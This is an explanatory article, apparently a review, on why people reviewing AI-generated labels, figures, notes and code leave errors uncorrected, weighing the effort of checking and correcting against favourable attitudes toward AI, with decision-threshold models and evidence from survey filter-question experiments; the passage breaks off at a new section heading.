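# Why people leave AI errors uncorrected: the effort of correcting and favourable attitudes toward the system

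## What it means to leave an AI error uncorrected

People now review a lot of work that an AI has done first, such as labels, figures, drafts and code. The reviewer decides whether to accept the AI's output, and often lets mistakes through. Two of the reasons researchers have proposed are that correcting an error takes effort and that the reviewer thought well of AI before starting the work.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gave reviewers the simple task of marking an AI's answer correct or incorrect. The screen shows a table from a company's report with its carbon dioxide emissions for 2019 and 2020. Above the table is the sentence "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The number 533 appears in the Scope 3 row under 2020, but the rules at the bottom of the screen also require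 the figure to cover the whole company, be an absolute amount rather than a percentage, be in tonnes, and follow the standard definitions of the scopes. A hurried reviewer can match the number to the cell without checking these other requirements.

In pre-annotation, a form of data labelling, a machine proposes a label or value and a person confirms or changes it. The finished labels often train other AI systems, so an error that the reviewer accepts can affect those systems too. Similarly, clinicians review notes that software has drafted from a consultation, teachers review proposed marks, and programmers approve code and the text around it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how a small error might spread through a review process built from several AI agents. In its scenario, one agent links a minor change in the user interface to an unrelated problem report, and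 the programmer approves the link without reading it. Other agents then summarise the change wrongly and pick human reviewers with the wrong expertise.

### Noticing, flagging and repairing

To correct an error, the reviewer has to notice that the output is wrong, flag it (mark it as wrong), and repair it (supply the right answer). Some jobs require only the first two steps.

McBride, Rogers and Fisk, in a review of research on automation errors, divide the process differently, into detecting, understanding and correcting. Understanding the error matters little for a single number, since a reviewer can reject 533 without knowing where the AI got it. It matters much more when an AI agent has carried out a long series of actions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes how people supervise such agents. They look at the result, search back through the agent's history for the first bad step,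 correct it, and then wait while the agent redoes everything after it.

An error can go uncorrected because the reviewer never checked whether the output was right. Checking takes time and effort. For the emissions figure, the reviewer has to find the row and the column and read the rules. For a summary of a long medical record, the reviewer may have to read the record.

A reviewer who checks the AI's output may not know enough to notice an error. For example, companies can calculate the emissions from their purchased electricity in more than one way, and a reviewer who doesn't know this can look at the cell containing the error and see nothing wrong. A reviewer may also notice an error without knowing how to correct it. If the AI has reported a percentage where the rules call for tonnes, the reviewer knows that the value is wrong but may not know the right one.

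Reviewers may also notice or suspect an error but leave it because flagging it would take extra time and effort, such as typing a value, writing a justification or redoing a paragraph. The effort of correcting an error need not match the effort of checking for it. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which offers designers a way to look for harms before they build a system, puts the ease of detecting an error and the effort of mitigating it on separate axes. A garbled paragraph in a translation is easy to spot but slow to rewrite, while a wrong digit in a long table is hard to spot but quick to fix.

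The effort of correcting an error can influence reviewers before they start to correct it. If pressing "incorrect" opens a box where the reviewer must enter the right value, and pressing "correct" does not, a reviewer with a mild suspicion has a reason to press "correct". A reviewer who has learned to expect the box may not look very hard for errors. In both cases the record contains only a wrong value that somebody accepted, so we can't tell from it whether the person failed to look, didn't know, or couldn't be bothered.

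Reviewers also have reasons other than effort or ignorance for leaving an error uncorrected. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Leaving repair aside, a reviewer can accept or flag, and the AI's output can be right or wrong. That gives four kinds of case, with a letter for the number of each:

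| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | a (good decision) | b (undercorrection) |
| **Reviewer flags it** | c (overcorrection) | d (good decision) |

Three measures follow, and Beck and colleagues define them in the same way with other symbols:

- Undercorrection rate = b / (b + d), the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts.
- Overcorrection rate = c / (a + c), the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects.
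- Accuracy = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d), the share of all outputs that the reviewer judges properly.

Terms vary by field. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) calls undercorrection "overreliance" and overcorrection "underreliance", and explains both as the result of weighing costs and benefits. Accuracy in this sense does not depend on the quality of the repair, so someone who flags a wrong value and replaces it with another wrong value has still made an accurate judgement.

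Accuracy can mislead badly when errors are rare. Take 100 outputs of which 5 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything without reading gets 95 right, for an accuracy of 95%. A careful colleague catches 4 of the 5 errors but also flags 10 of the 95 good outputs. That makes 85 + 4 = 89 proper judgements, or 89%. The careful reviewer scores lower, although the reviewer who read nothing has an undercorrection rate of 100% and the colleague one of 20%. If instead 50 of the 100 outputs were wrong, accepting everything would score 50%, and the colleague, with the same habits, about 85%. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are wrong,

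accuracy = 1 − [p × undercorrection rate + (1 − p) × overcorrection rate],

so when p is small the overcorrection rate dominates and undercorrection hardly registers.

The two error rates also tend to trade off against each other. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the reviewer's job with signal detection theory, a general account of decisions made from uncertain evidence. They separate sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, the person's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of apparent evidence. Sensitivity roughly corresponds to noticing an error, and response bias to flagging it.

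An example shows why the separation is useful. Suppose the suspicion that outputs arouse follows a bell curve, and wrong outputs arouse on average two standard deviations more of it than right ones. A reviewer whose threshold for flagging is midway between the two averages will accept 16% of the wrong outputs (undercorrection) and reject 16% of the right ones (overcorrection). Suppose the same reviewer, still equally able to tell right outputs from wrong ones, then requires one standard deviation more suspicion before flagging, perhaps because flagging has become a nuisance. Undercorrection rises to 50% and overcorrection drops to about 2%. If half the outputs are wrong, accuracy falls from 84% to 74%, but if only 5 in 100 are wrong, accuracy rises from 84% to 95%. A form that discourages flagging could therefore let more errors through while improving overall accuracy.

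### Liking, trusting and expecting accuracy

Thinking well of an AI can refer to several different states of mind in a reviewer. The least specific is liking, or a favourable attitude, which here means a general positive view of AI or automation. A person holds this view before seeing the output in question and may hold it without knowing anything about the particular system.

Expected accuracy is a belief about a tool's performance, for example that it gets about 95 values in 100 right. Unlike liking the tool, this belief can be true or false, and anyone with the tool's record can check it.

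Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of what others will do. They distinguish it from reliance, which is an action. A reviewer who accepts a wrong output is relying on the system, whether or not they trust it.

Liking an AI system, expecting it to be accurate and trusting it can easily occur separately. A translator who resents machine translation may still expect it to handle a weather report without error. An AI enthusiast may know that one tool is very bad with tables. A doctor may expect drafting software to be right 99 times in 100 but have little trust in it, refusing to sign off a drug dose unread because the one error could harm a patient.

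These distinctions affect what a remedy would have to change. If enthusiasts accept more errors because they expect fewer of them, showing them the system's true error rate might help, but it might not change their behaviour if liking the system affects them more directly. People can also leave errors uncorrected without having a good opinion of the AI, since, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, they also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

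### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Three established terms sit close to this subject, and it is easy to take them for explanations that they don't provide.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. The idea developed in aviation research, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two kinds of error that can result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong directive from the aid. Undercorrection mostly resembles a commission error, since the wrong output is visible on the screen, but it can also resemble an omission error, as when a reviewer approves a clinical note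 without noticing that the software left out an allergy.

Skitka also considers whether people who make commission errors never look for other evidence, or see it and discount it in favour of the machine. The definition of automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes this discounting of contradictory information. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also uses the term, and obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable their overseers to stay aware of the bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) ties the related term complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

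The term "automation bias" largely names a behaviour without explaining it. Reviewers might miss an error because checking is tiresome, or because a favourable attitude toward the system makes checking seem pointless, and attributing the miss to "automation bias" does not identify which. The term also does not cover a reviewer who checks a figure, sees that it is wrong and accepts it to avoid the typing. That reviewer has not substituted the machine's judgement for their own, and the effort of correcting is enough to explain why the error stays.

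In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) count automation bias only where an expert first gave a correct answer alone and then abandoned it for the AI's wrong one. The undercorrection rate is a cruder measure because it includes errors that the reviewer would have made without any AI, through lack of knowledge.

Anchoring is the pull of the first value that a person sees on the person's own later estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and in their demonstrations the first value could be quite irrelevant to the question. For numerical estimates researchers often measure the pull as the weight of advice:

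weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If a pathologist first puts the share of tumour cells in an image at 40%, sees an AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of zero would mean the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean the pathologist adopted it outright. A weight above zero does not prove an error, since moving halfway toward an independent and competent second opinion is often sensible. Rosbach and colleagues report that some researchers class anchoring as a facet of automation bias. Anchoring differs from a favourable attitude because the source need not matter. A number from a disliked system, or from no system at all, can still pull a judgement toward it. Anchoring also does not depend on wanting to avoid the effort of correcting, since a reviewer might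 work the value out again in full and still land too near the one on the screen.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave that name to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. In a review task, one would expect this tendency to cause overcorrection rather than uncorrected errors, with reviewers rejecting good outputs after a few bad ones. In this original sense, algorithm aversion is a reaction to experience, whereas a favourable attitude exists before the first output appears. Other writers, including Beck and colleagues, use the term more broadly for distrust of automated decisions, which is hard to distinguish from a low score on an attitude scale.

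## Theories of when a reviewer will correct

Suppose a reviewer has glanced at the 533 in the emissions table and thinks there is some chance, p, that it is wrong. Call B what the reviewer gains by catching a real error, compared with letting it through, and L what the reviewer loses by flagging a figure that was right. The correction cost, c, is the extra work that follows any flag. Flagging pays when

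pB − (1 − p)L − c > 0,

which is the same as

p > (L + c) / (B + L).

The right-hand side is a threshold, the probability of error above which a reviewer will flag the figure. Suppose B = 10 and L = 5. If flagging takes no extra work (c = 0), the threshold is 5/15, or 0.33. If pressing "incorrect" opens a box that takes effort to fill in (c = 3), the threshold is 8/15, or 0.53. A reviewer who thinks an error 45% likely will therefore flag the figure when there is no box and accept it when there is one. Once c reaches B, the threshold reaches 1, and even a reviewer who is certain of the error leaves it uncorrected.

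With the box, the reviewer no longer corrects outputs whose p lies between 0.33 and 0.53. Some of these outputs are wrong and others are right, so undercorrection rises and overcorrection falls. An experiment can therefore test whether increasing the effort of correcting moves the two error rates in opposite directions.

When 100 outputs each have a 45% chance of being wrong, a reviewer with no box to fill in flags them all, which on average catches 45 errors and rejects 55 right answers. On the values above, this gains 45 × 10 − 55 × 5 = 175. Filling in the box for every flag would subtract 100 × 3 = 300, so a reviewer who has to do so is better off accepting all the outputs. An employer who shares the reviewer's B and L but does none of the typing then loses the 175.

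Nobody works this out while reviewing. The theory assumes only that people flag less readily when flagging is more trouble. Rules of this form are older than AI review. *The threshold model revisited* starts from the medical version, which gives the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derived a rule for people who either accept an AI's recommendation or solve the problem themselves. A right answer adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts β, and solving the problem subtracts λ for the effort. Someone who never errs when solving alone should accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least 1 − λ/(1 + β). With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75, so this person would knowingly accept a one-in-four chance of error. If β is 9, the threshold rises to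 0.95.

### Paying to look

So far p has been fixed, but a reviewer can change it by checking, and checking has its own cost. Call that k, and suppose for simplicity that a check always settles whether the output is right. A reviewer who checks pays k every time and gains B − c in the cases where there is an error. Checking beats accepting unread when

p > k / (B − c),

and it beats flagging unread when

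p < 1 − k / (L + c).

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived a similar pair of thresholds for doctors deciding whether to order a test. The doctor withholds treatment without testing below the lower threshold and treats without testing above the upper one.

With B = 10, L = 5, k = 1 and no effort needed to correct, a reviewer should check any output whose chance of error is between 0.10 and 0.80. The lower limit matters more in practice, since most outputs of a decent system arouse little suspicion. Doubling the effort of checking raises that limit to 0.20. If the effort of checking stays at 1 but the effort of correcting rises to 3, the limit is 0.14, because finding an error is worth less when correcting it takes effort.

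The two costs should still have different effects. A higher correction cost raises both limits, so reviewers accept more outputs unread and reject fewer unread. A higher checking cost raises the lower limit and lowers the upper one. Reviewers then accept more outputs unread and, if there are any very suspicious ones, reject more of those unread too, so both error rates can rise. An interface that changes both costs at once will make these effects harder to tell apart, which is a good reason for an experiment to vary the costs separately.

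*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly separates monitoring, which requires awareness of what the system is doing, from intervention, which requires the means to stop or change it. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that AI has greatly reduced the work of producing scientific papers without comparably reducing the work of verifying them, and that each new reader who wants to verify a paper has to repeat that work.

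AI advice can also change how much checking people do. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model someone who hears the advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. They score only the quality of the final action, not the effort. If the person responds optimally to the advice, it never lowers average quality when the world has two possible states, but it can when there are three. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a mild condition (probability 0.3), a condition that treatment makes worse (0.6) or a severe one (0.1). Without AI, the doctor gathers diagnostic information first. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to skip the tests, even though they would have improved the decision. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under a standard measure of information cost, advice doesn't lower average quality in classification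 tasks where every correct label is worth the same. In review work, some errors often matter more than others. For example, a missed allergy in a clinical note is far more serious than a misspelt street name.

### Where a favourable attitude comes in

The simplest way to include attitude is to treat it as the reviewer's belief, before looking, about how likely an output is to be wrong. Suppose a sceptic expects 30% of outputs to be wrong and an enthusiast expects 10%. Both then notice an oddity in a figure, of a kind that is three times as likely to appear when the figure is wrong as when it is right. The sceptic's odds of an error go from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 0.56. The enthusiast's go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 0.25. If both flag a figure when the probability of an error exceeds 0.53, the sceptic flags this one and the enthusiast accepts it, although they have seen the same evidence and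 correcting it would take them the same effort.

In this version, the effects of effort and attitude add up. When correcting takes no effort, the sceptic needs evidence of only about 1.2:1 to flag an error, and the enthusiast needs 4.5:1. When the effort is set at 3, the sceptic needs 2.7:1 and the enthusiast 10.3:1.

The sceptic may be the one making the mistake. If one output in ten is wrong, the enthusiast has the right expectation and the sceptic flags too many outputs. *Beyond AI advice (2026)* treats taking advice as a signal detection task and reaches a related conclusion, that leaning toward acceptance improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt them when the person is more accurate.

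A favourable attitude might also make people check less carefully and so miss odd details, or make them reluctant to contradict the system even when they doubt it. Reluctance acts like extra effort in flagging an error. If it adds 3 units to a correction cost of 3, the threshold for flagging becomes 11/15, or 0.73, so a reviewer who puts the chance of an error at 0.56 accepts the output despite thinking it is probably wrong.

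These explanations predict different things about enthusiasts, compared with sceptics:

| A favourable attitude makes reviewers... | Chance of error they state beforehand | Time they spend on the evidence | Pattern of flags | Effect of telling everyone the true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expect fewer errors | Lower | Same, if the task makes everyone look | As good at telling right from wrong, but fewer flags of both | Gap closes |
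| look less hard | Same | Less | Worse at telling right from wrong | Gap mostly stays |
| reluctant to contradict the system | Same | Same | As good at telling right from wrong, but fewer flags of both | Gap stays |

The pattern of a reviewer's flags can reveal careless checking, but it cannot show whether the reviewer expected few errors or was reluctant to correct them. In the signal detection formulas in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation (2018)*, the best threshold depends on both how common the signal is and the benefits and drawbacks of responding, so a change in either can produce the same shift in threshold. Overall accuracy is even less useful. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias (2026)*, evaluations based on accuracy and agreement with the AI fail to reveal whether a design has moved people's evidence threshold.

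A researcher therefore has to ask reviewers how likely each output is to be wrong, as well as for their decisions. One option is to have reviewers bet privately on whether each output is wrong, separately from flagging it. Reviewers who are reluctant to correct would accept some outputs they had bet against, whereas reviewers who expect few errors would flag the outputs they bet against.

A reviewer who expects few errors has less reason to check. If checking takes 1 unit of effort and correcting takes 3, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 0.14, so the sceptic, who puts it at 0.3, checks and the enthusiast, who puts it at 0.1, doesn't. Finding that enthusiasts spend less time on the source document therefore doesn't show that attitude affects attention directly. To show that, a study would also have to give everyone the same expectation, for instance by publishing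 the error rate, and test whether the difference in time remained.

### Two models from 2026

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put checking and correcting into one model of a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI. A worker who delegates chooses an amount of verification effort, s. More effort gives a better chance, φ(s), of detecting an error if there is one, and costs C<sub>v</sub>(s). On finding an error the worker does the task again independently, which Huang and colleagues call re-execution, at the full cost C<sub>w</sub> of doing it by hand. The worker's surplus from checking is

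(1 − p<sub>a</sub>) × [(b + ℓ)p<sub>w</sub> − C<sub>w</sub>] × φ(s) − C<sub>v</sub>(s),

where p<sub>a</sub> and p<sub>w</sub> are the chances that the AI and the worker get the task right, b is the worker's benefit from success and ℓ the worker's loss from failure. The cost of re-execution is inside the square bracket, so it reduces the value of finding an error and with it the reason to look for one.

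In the model's default settings, the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker is right 75% of the time, and b + ℓ is 14. If the effort of redoing the task is set at 5, a worker has to score above 0.26 on the model's scale of verification skill for any checking to be worthwhile. If it is set at 2, a score of 0.17 is enough.

The worker's best choice in the model is always to do the task by hand, to delegate and check, or to delegate without checking, and a small difference in skill can change which is best. When Huang and colleagues raise the AI's accuracy by five percentage points, some workers who are efficient at the task but poor at verification stop doing it by hand and accept the AI's answers unchecked, and the value of their work to the employer falls. Overconfidence in the AI does similar harm, because unchecked delegation also spreads if workers believe the AI is right 70% of the time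 when the true figure is 65%. Making correction easier by reducing the effort of re-execution by a fifth, to represent a worker who salvages part of the AI's draft, leaves the results almost unchanged.

The model assumes a worker who maximises a known payoff and, in the basic version, knows exactly how accurate the AI is. It also assumes that workers never flag a correct answer, so it cannot address the prediction that overcorrection falls as correcting takes more effort. Huang and colleagues fit the model to 38 X-ray cases read by one clinician, after dropping the cases (4.9% of the total) in which the clinician seemed to have overridden a correct AI reading. They present this as an illustration of how to map data onto the model, so it doesn't measure how the effort of correcting affects anyone.

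*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose between solving a task themselves, accepting an AI's answer unchecked, and verifying it. Each person keeps an estimate of the AI's quality and updates it from experience. Verifying reveals how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives a weaker and more favourable signal, so people who stop checking also learn less about how often the AI is wrong.

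In the version with colleagues, unchecked acceptance becomes more attractive to people the more they see others doing it. As Biswas raises this social pull from zero to its maximum, the share of tasks that people verify falls from 29% to 0.2%. Biswas then tests some remedies in a setting with a weak AI and hard tasks, where people initially verify 4% of tasks. Making colleagues' verification visible raises that share to 100%. Weakening the social pull of unchecked use raises it to 17%, and cutting the effort of verification by three-quarters raises it to only 12%.

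Biswas concludes that making checking easier is the least effective intervention. That ranking deserves some caution because it depends on how strongly each intervention is applied, and the simulated influence of seeing others verify was more than three times as strong as that of seeing them accept. In Biswas's own sensitivity analysis, verification cost was also the largest influence on overreliance in the same difficult setting. The simulation counts the effort of fixing an error as part of the verification cost, so it cannot test the two separately. Unchecked use spreads between colleagues because Biswas included a term in the model that makes it spread. Biswas offers this result as a hypothesis to test in real offices rather than a forecast.

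### A sensible saving or a bias?

In both models, people can let errors through while acting sensibly on what they know. Many psychologists would call the same behaviour a bias. The disagreement matters because a reviewer who is saving effort should correct more errors when correcting is easier or the stakes are higher, while a biased reviewer may not.

Vasconcelos and colleagues make the best case for the first view. They point out that people readily stop overrelying on AI when doing so would hurt them. Few people send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, and most will override a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them. If overreliance were a fixed habit, people would defer to the system in these cases too. Their account also explains why showing people an AI's reasoning has often failed to reduce overreliance. If reading the explanation takes about as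 much effort as doing the task, it saves the reviewer no effort. Their maze experiments, which varied effort and pay, support the same view.

A choice can be sensible for the reviewer and still bad for others. Suppose a missed error means a loss of 10 for the reviewer but 100 for the employer. With the other numbers as before, the reviewer flags only when the chance of error is above 0.53, while the employer would want a flag whenever it is above 0.08.

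*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* separates accepting AI advice too often from accepting the wrong advice. It compares a participant with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the AI's advice equally often but chooses the best occasions to do so. Any shortfall against that ideal comes from failing to tell good advice from bad, so being more cautious in general would not fix it.

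The strongest evidence for the bias view comes from a setting where saving effort can't be the explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. People could always decline to answer, which takes almost no effort and less than asking the AI. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. People with access to AI still declined much less often when money was at stake. When a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, the figures were 21% and 2%. In a later experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, they were 41% and 8%. Access to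 the AI also raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76 when no money was at stake, while making them less accurate.

This is a serious problem for the idea that people accept AI errors only to save themselves work, but weaker evidence that the participants were unreasonable. They did not know that the experimenters had picked questions the AI would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues report that several newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so a person used to those models had some grounds for expecting a good answer. Under the threshold rule, that person acts properly on a mistaken prior. The participants also responded to the stakes. With the reminders, those playing for money asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others.

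In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They gave people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether the AI's answers were right. In the first of three experiments, compared with working without AI, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more surrendered more, as did people who scored lower on enjoyment of effortful thinking. In the third experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, combining a 20-cent bonus with immediate feedback raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%.

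Each side can cite that result. The rise fits the idea that people weigh effort against reward, but the bonus and the feedback came together, and the feedback could have worked by teaching people that the AI makes mistakes. People still went along with 58% of the faulty advice. That was a sensible way to save effort only if 20 cents was too little to justify a minute's thought, or if people still expected the AI to be right after seeing it fail.

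## Earlier evidence from surveys, clerical coding and data labelling

Survey researchers tested the effort explanation long before people reviewed AI output. Many questionnaires contain filter questions, which determine whether a person is asked more about a topic. Someone who answers "yes" to "Have you ever held a full-time job?" may then have to give the dates of the most recent job, the weekly hours and the industry, while someone who answers "no" goes straight to the next filter. After a few rounds, people can work out that "yes" makes the interview longer.

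In a chapter of Engel's *Survey Measurements* (2015), Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman use the term motivated misreporting for respondents distorting their answers to shorten the interview. They distinguish this from the better-known problem of respondents hiding embarrassing facts, such as illegal drug use. They add that interviewers may also record wrong answers to finish sooner. On filter questions, the distortion produces too few "yes" answers, which is called motivated underreporting.

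### Learning what a "yes" brings

The usual test compares two ways of ordering the same questions. In the interleaved format, follow-ups come straight after the filter question that triggered them. In the grouped format, people answer all the filter questions first, so they learn that a "yes" leads to more questions only when it is too late to avoid them. Random assignment to the formats should leave both groups with about the same number of true "yes" answers to give, so fewer "yes" answers in the interleaved group would need another explanation.

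Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, made this comparison in four datasets:

| Survey | Respondents | Filters | Follow-ups per "yes" | "Yes" when interleaved | "Yes" when grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch web panel, April 2012 | 3,767 | 13 | 2 | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Dutch web panel, May 2012 | 3,601 | 13 | 2 | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| German telephone survey, 2011 | 1,200 | 18 | 4 | 37.9% | 42.4% |
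| US face-to-face survey, 2013 | 304 | 16 | up to 6 | 46.2% | 49.5% |

(Their table swaps the two row labels, but the interleaved format has the lower figure in both their text and their regressions.) The difference is about one filter question per person, or half a question in the American survey, where it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bach and colleagues suggest that people may be more honest with an interviewer in the room.

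Early experiments with the two formats asked about mental health, so respondents might have said "no" to avoid the topic rather than the extra work. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, therefore used mainly non-sensitive topics. The format still made a difference in most cases. The gap between the two versions widened as people met more filters, and it was bigger when the follow-ups were hard to answer. Both patterns would be expected if people learn as they go that "yes" leads to more questions, and have more reason to say "no" when those questions are hard.

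The difference between the formats could also come from acquiescence, a tendency to say "yes" to any yes/no question. In that case, the errors would be in the grouped format, where people say "yes" too readily, rather than in the interleaved one. To check the answers against the truth, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*, linked responses from the German telephone survey to administrative records. They found strong support for motivated underreporting and less for acquiescence, and the grouped format gave more accurate answers.

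They also found that the underreporting does not always occur. Kreuter and colleagues, who could also check some of the respondents' answers, had found no evidence that grouping reduced error. So it is well established that people say "yes" less often when a "yes" immediately creates more work, but it is less certain how many of the missing "yes" answers would have been true.

The German result is still a clean test of the effort explanation, because people usually know whether they have ever had a full-time job, so they have little to check. They also gain almost nothing from answering accurately. Extra work can evidently be enough to stop people from giving an answer they know is right.

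### A follow-up that people have to type

Wright (2026), in *Asking follow-up probes for selected responses in survey scales can affect responses*, tested a setup more like a review form. Wright gave 1,048 people recruited online a 12-item health questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether they had felt capable of making decisions more or less than usual. For half of them, each answer that suggested a psychological problem opened a box where they had to describe an example in at least 50 characters, while the other half never saw a box.

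People without the box gave 5.17 worrying answers on average, and people with it gave 3.26. On the first item, 38.2% of people without the box and 38.1% of people with it gave a worrying answer. By the tenth item, the figures were 43.5% and 16.6%. The introduction had warned everyone that some people would get follow-up questions depending on their answers, but the gap appeared only after people could have seen the box.

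They had a financial reason to avoid it. Wright paid everyone $2, and the questionnaire took 7.2 minutes on average with the boxes and 3.0 without, so people who never saw a box earned more than twice as much per hour.

Wright had no records to check the answers against. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was really so much healthier, but factors other than effort could explain the difference. Wright suggests that describing one bad episode might make it harder to recall another, or might change what people count as worth reporting. Writing about one's own distress is also more unpleasant than typing a corrected emissions figure. The size of this effect is therefore a poor guide to what a correction box would do.

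### Who underreports, and what grouping costs

Bach and colleagues estimated how likely each person had been to take part in the survey, then compared the least likely quarter with the most likely. In these surveys, the order of the questions affected underreporting by about the same amount in both groups. Estimates of the difference ranged from 1.75 percentage points more underreporting among the reluctant people to 0.40 points less, and none was distinguishable from zero.

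*Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of this research, cites an estimate that households underreport their purchases by about 5 percentage points in the first wave of interviews for the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which feeds into the official measure of inflation. Eckman and a colleague then looked for further decline among more than 10,000 people who took part in four waves. The quality of their answers tended to improve, so people who learn to shorten an interview don't necessarily get better at it with every interview.

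Grouping the filter questions, instead of interleaving them with their follow-ups, may stop people from saying "no" to avoid the follow-ups, but they can still answer them badly. Kreuter and colleagues found more missing answers to the follow-ups in the grouped format. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, from the US Census Bureau, reports interview evidence that grouping may also make the questions more mentally demanding.

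Eckman and Kreuter (2015), in *Misreporting to looping questions in surveys*, explain this kind of trade-off by separating the burden of remembering from the burden of answering follow-up questions. A survey can ask "In how many different cities have you lived since you were 14?" and then ask follow-ups about each city. Respondents can't see the follow-ups coming, but they have to search their memory without help. Alternatively, the survey can cover one city at a time, asking after each whether the respondent then moved somewhere else. This makes remembering easier, but respondents learn that every further city means more questions. Eckman and Kreuter tested both versions in a German web survey with 1,102 respondents, asking about past employers as well as places. Neither version did better on both the accuracy of the events reported and the quality of the follow-up answers.

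The two burdens correspond roughly to the effort of checking and the effort of correcting. Remembering the cities is the work of finding the right answer, and answering the follow-ups is the work that comes from giving it.

### Checking another person's codes

Checking occupation codes at statistical offices is closer to AI review. People describe their occupations in their own words, and a coder gives each description a number from an official classification. A second person then verifies the code. In independent verification, the verifier codes the description without seeing the first code, and somebody settles any disagreements. In dependent verification, the verifier sees the first code and decides whether to change it.

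Suppose the first coder gets 100 of 1,000 descriptions wrong. An independent verifier who is also wrong one time in ten, and who chooses the same wrong code half the time when both are wrong, would miss 5 of these errors. A dependent verifier who accepts four in ten of the wrong codes would miss 40.

Independent verification takes more work, though. Someone has to recode all 1,000 descriptions and then settle 185 disagreements, 90 of them over codes that were already right. A dependent verifier who accepted only one wrong code in 20 would let through the same 5 errors with much less effort. The case against dependent verification therefore depends on how often seeing a wrong code leads people to accept it.

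In 2012 Lyberg and colleagues gave four reasons to expect that they would do so often. Beck and colleagues set these out as four principles:

- People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a code without evaluating it thoroughly.
- They use shortcuts, such as a first impression of how good the coder is, instead of assessing each case. This makes their errors systematic.
- Liking, or a sense of similarity, can overrule reasoning. A verifier may leave a code alone because it comes from someone familiar or apparently competent.
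- They expect a system to be logical rather than random. A verifier who sees an odd code may assume that some rule lies behind it.

The principles draw on social psychology, and Beck and colleagues were the first to test them experimentally on AI suggestions, with 2,784 participants. The principles are also broader than the two explanations considered here. The first, that people save mental effort, is mostly about checking, when the verifier doesn't think hard about the code. Beck and colleagues use it to predict that people will make fewer corrections when each one brings more work. The survey experiments support that prediction better than they support the principle itself, because respondents were avoiding follow-up questions, not the effort of thinking about the filter.

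The third principle similarly covers both liking a source and believing it to be competent.

Beck and colleagues did not test the fourth principle, because they couldn't observe whether people assumed a pattern, and people's acceptance of errors would not prove that they had. The principle still suggests that people may leave errors uncorrected even when they are neither lazy nor well disposed toward the system. For example, a reviewer who finds an emissions figure in an unexpected unit might reasonably suppose that the software was following an instruction.

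### What a suggestion does to labellers

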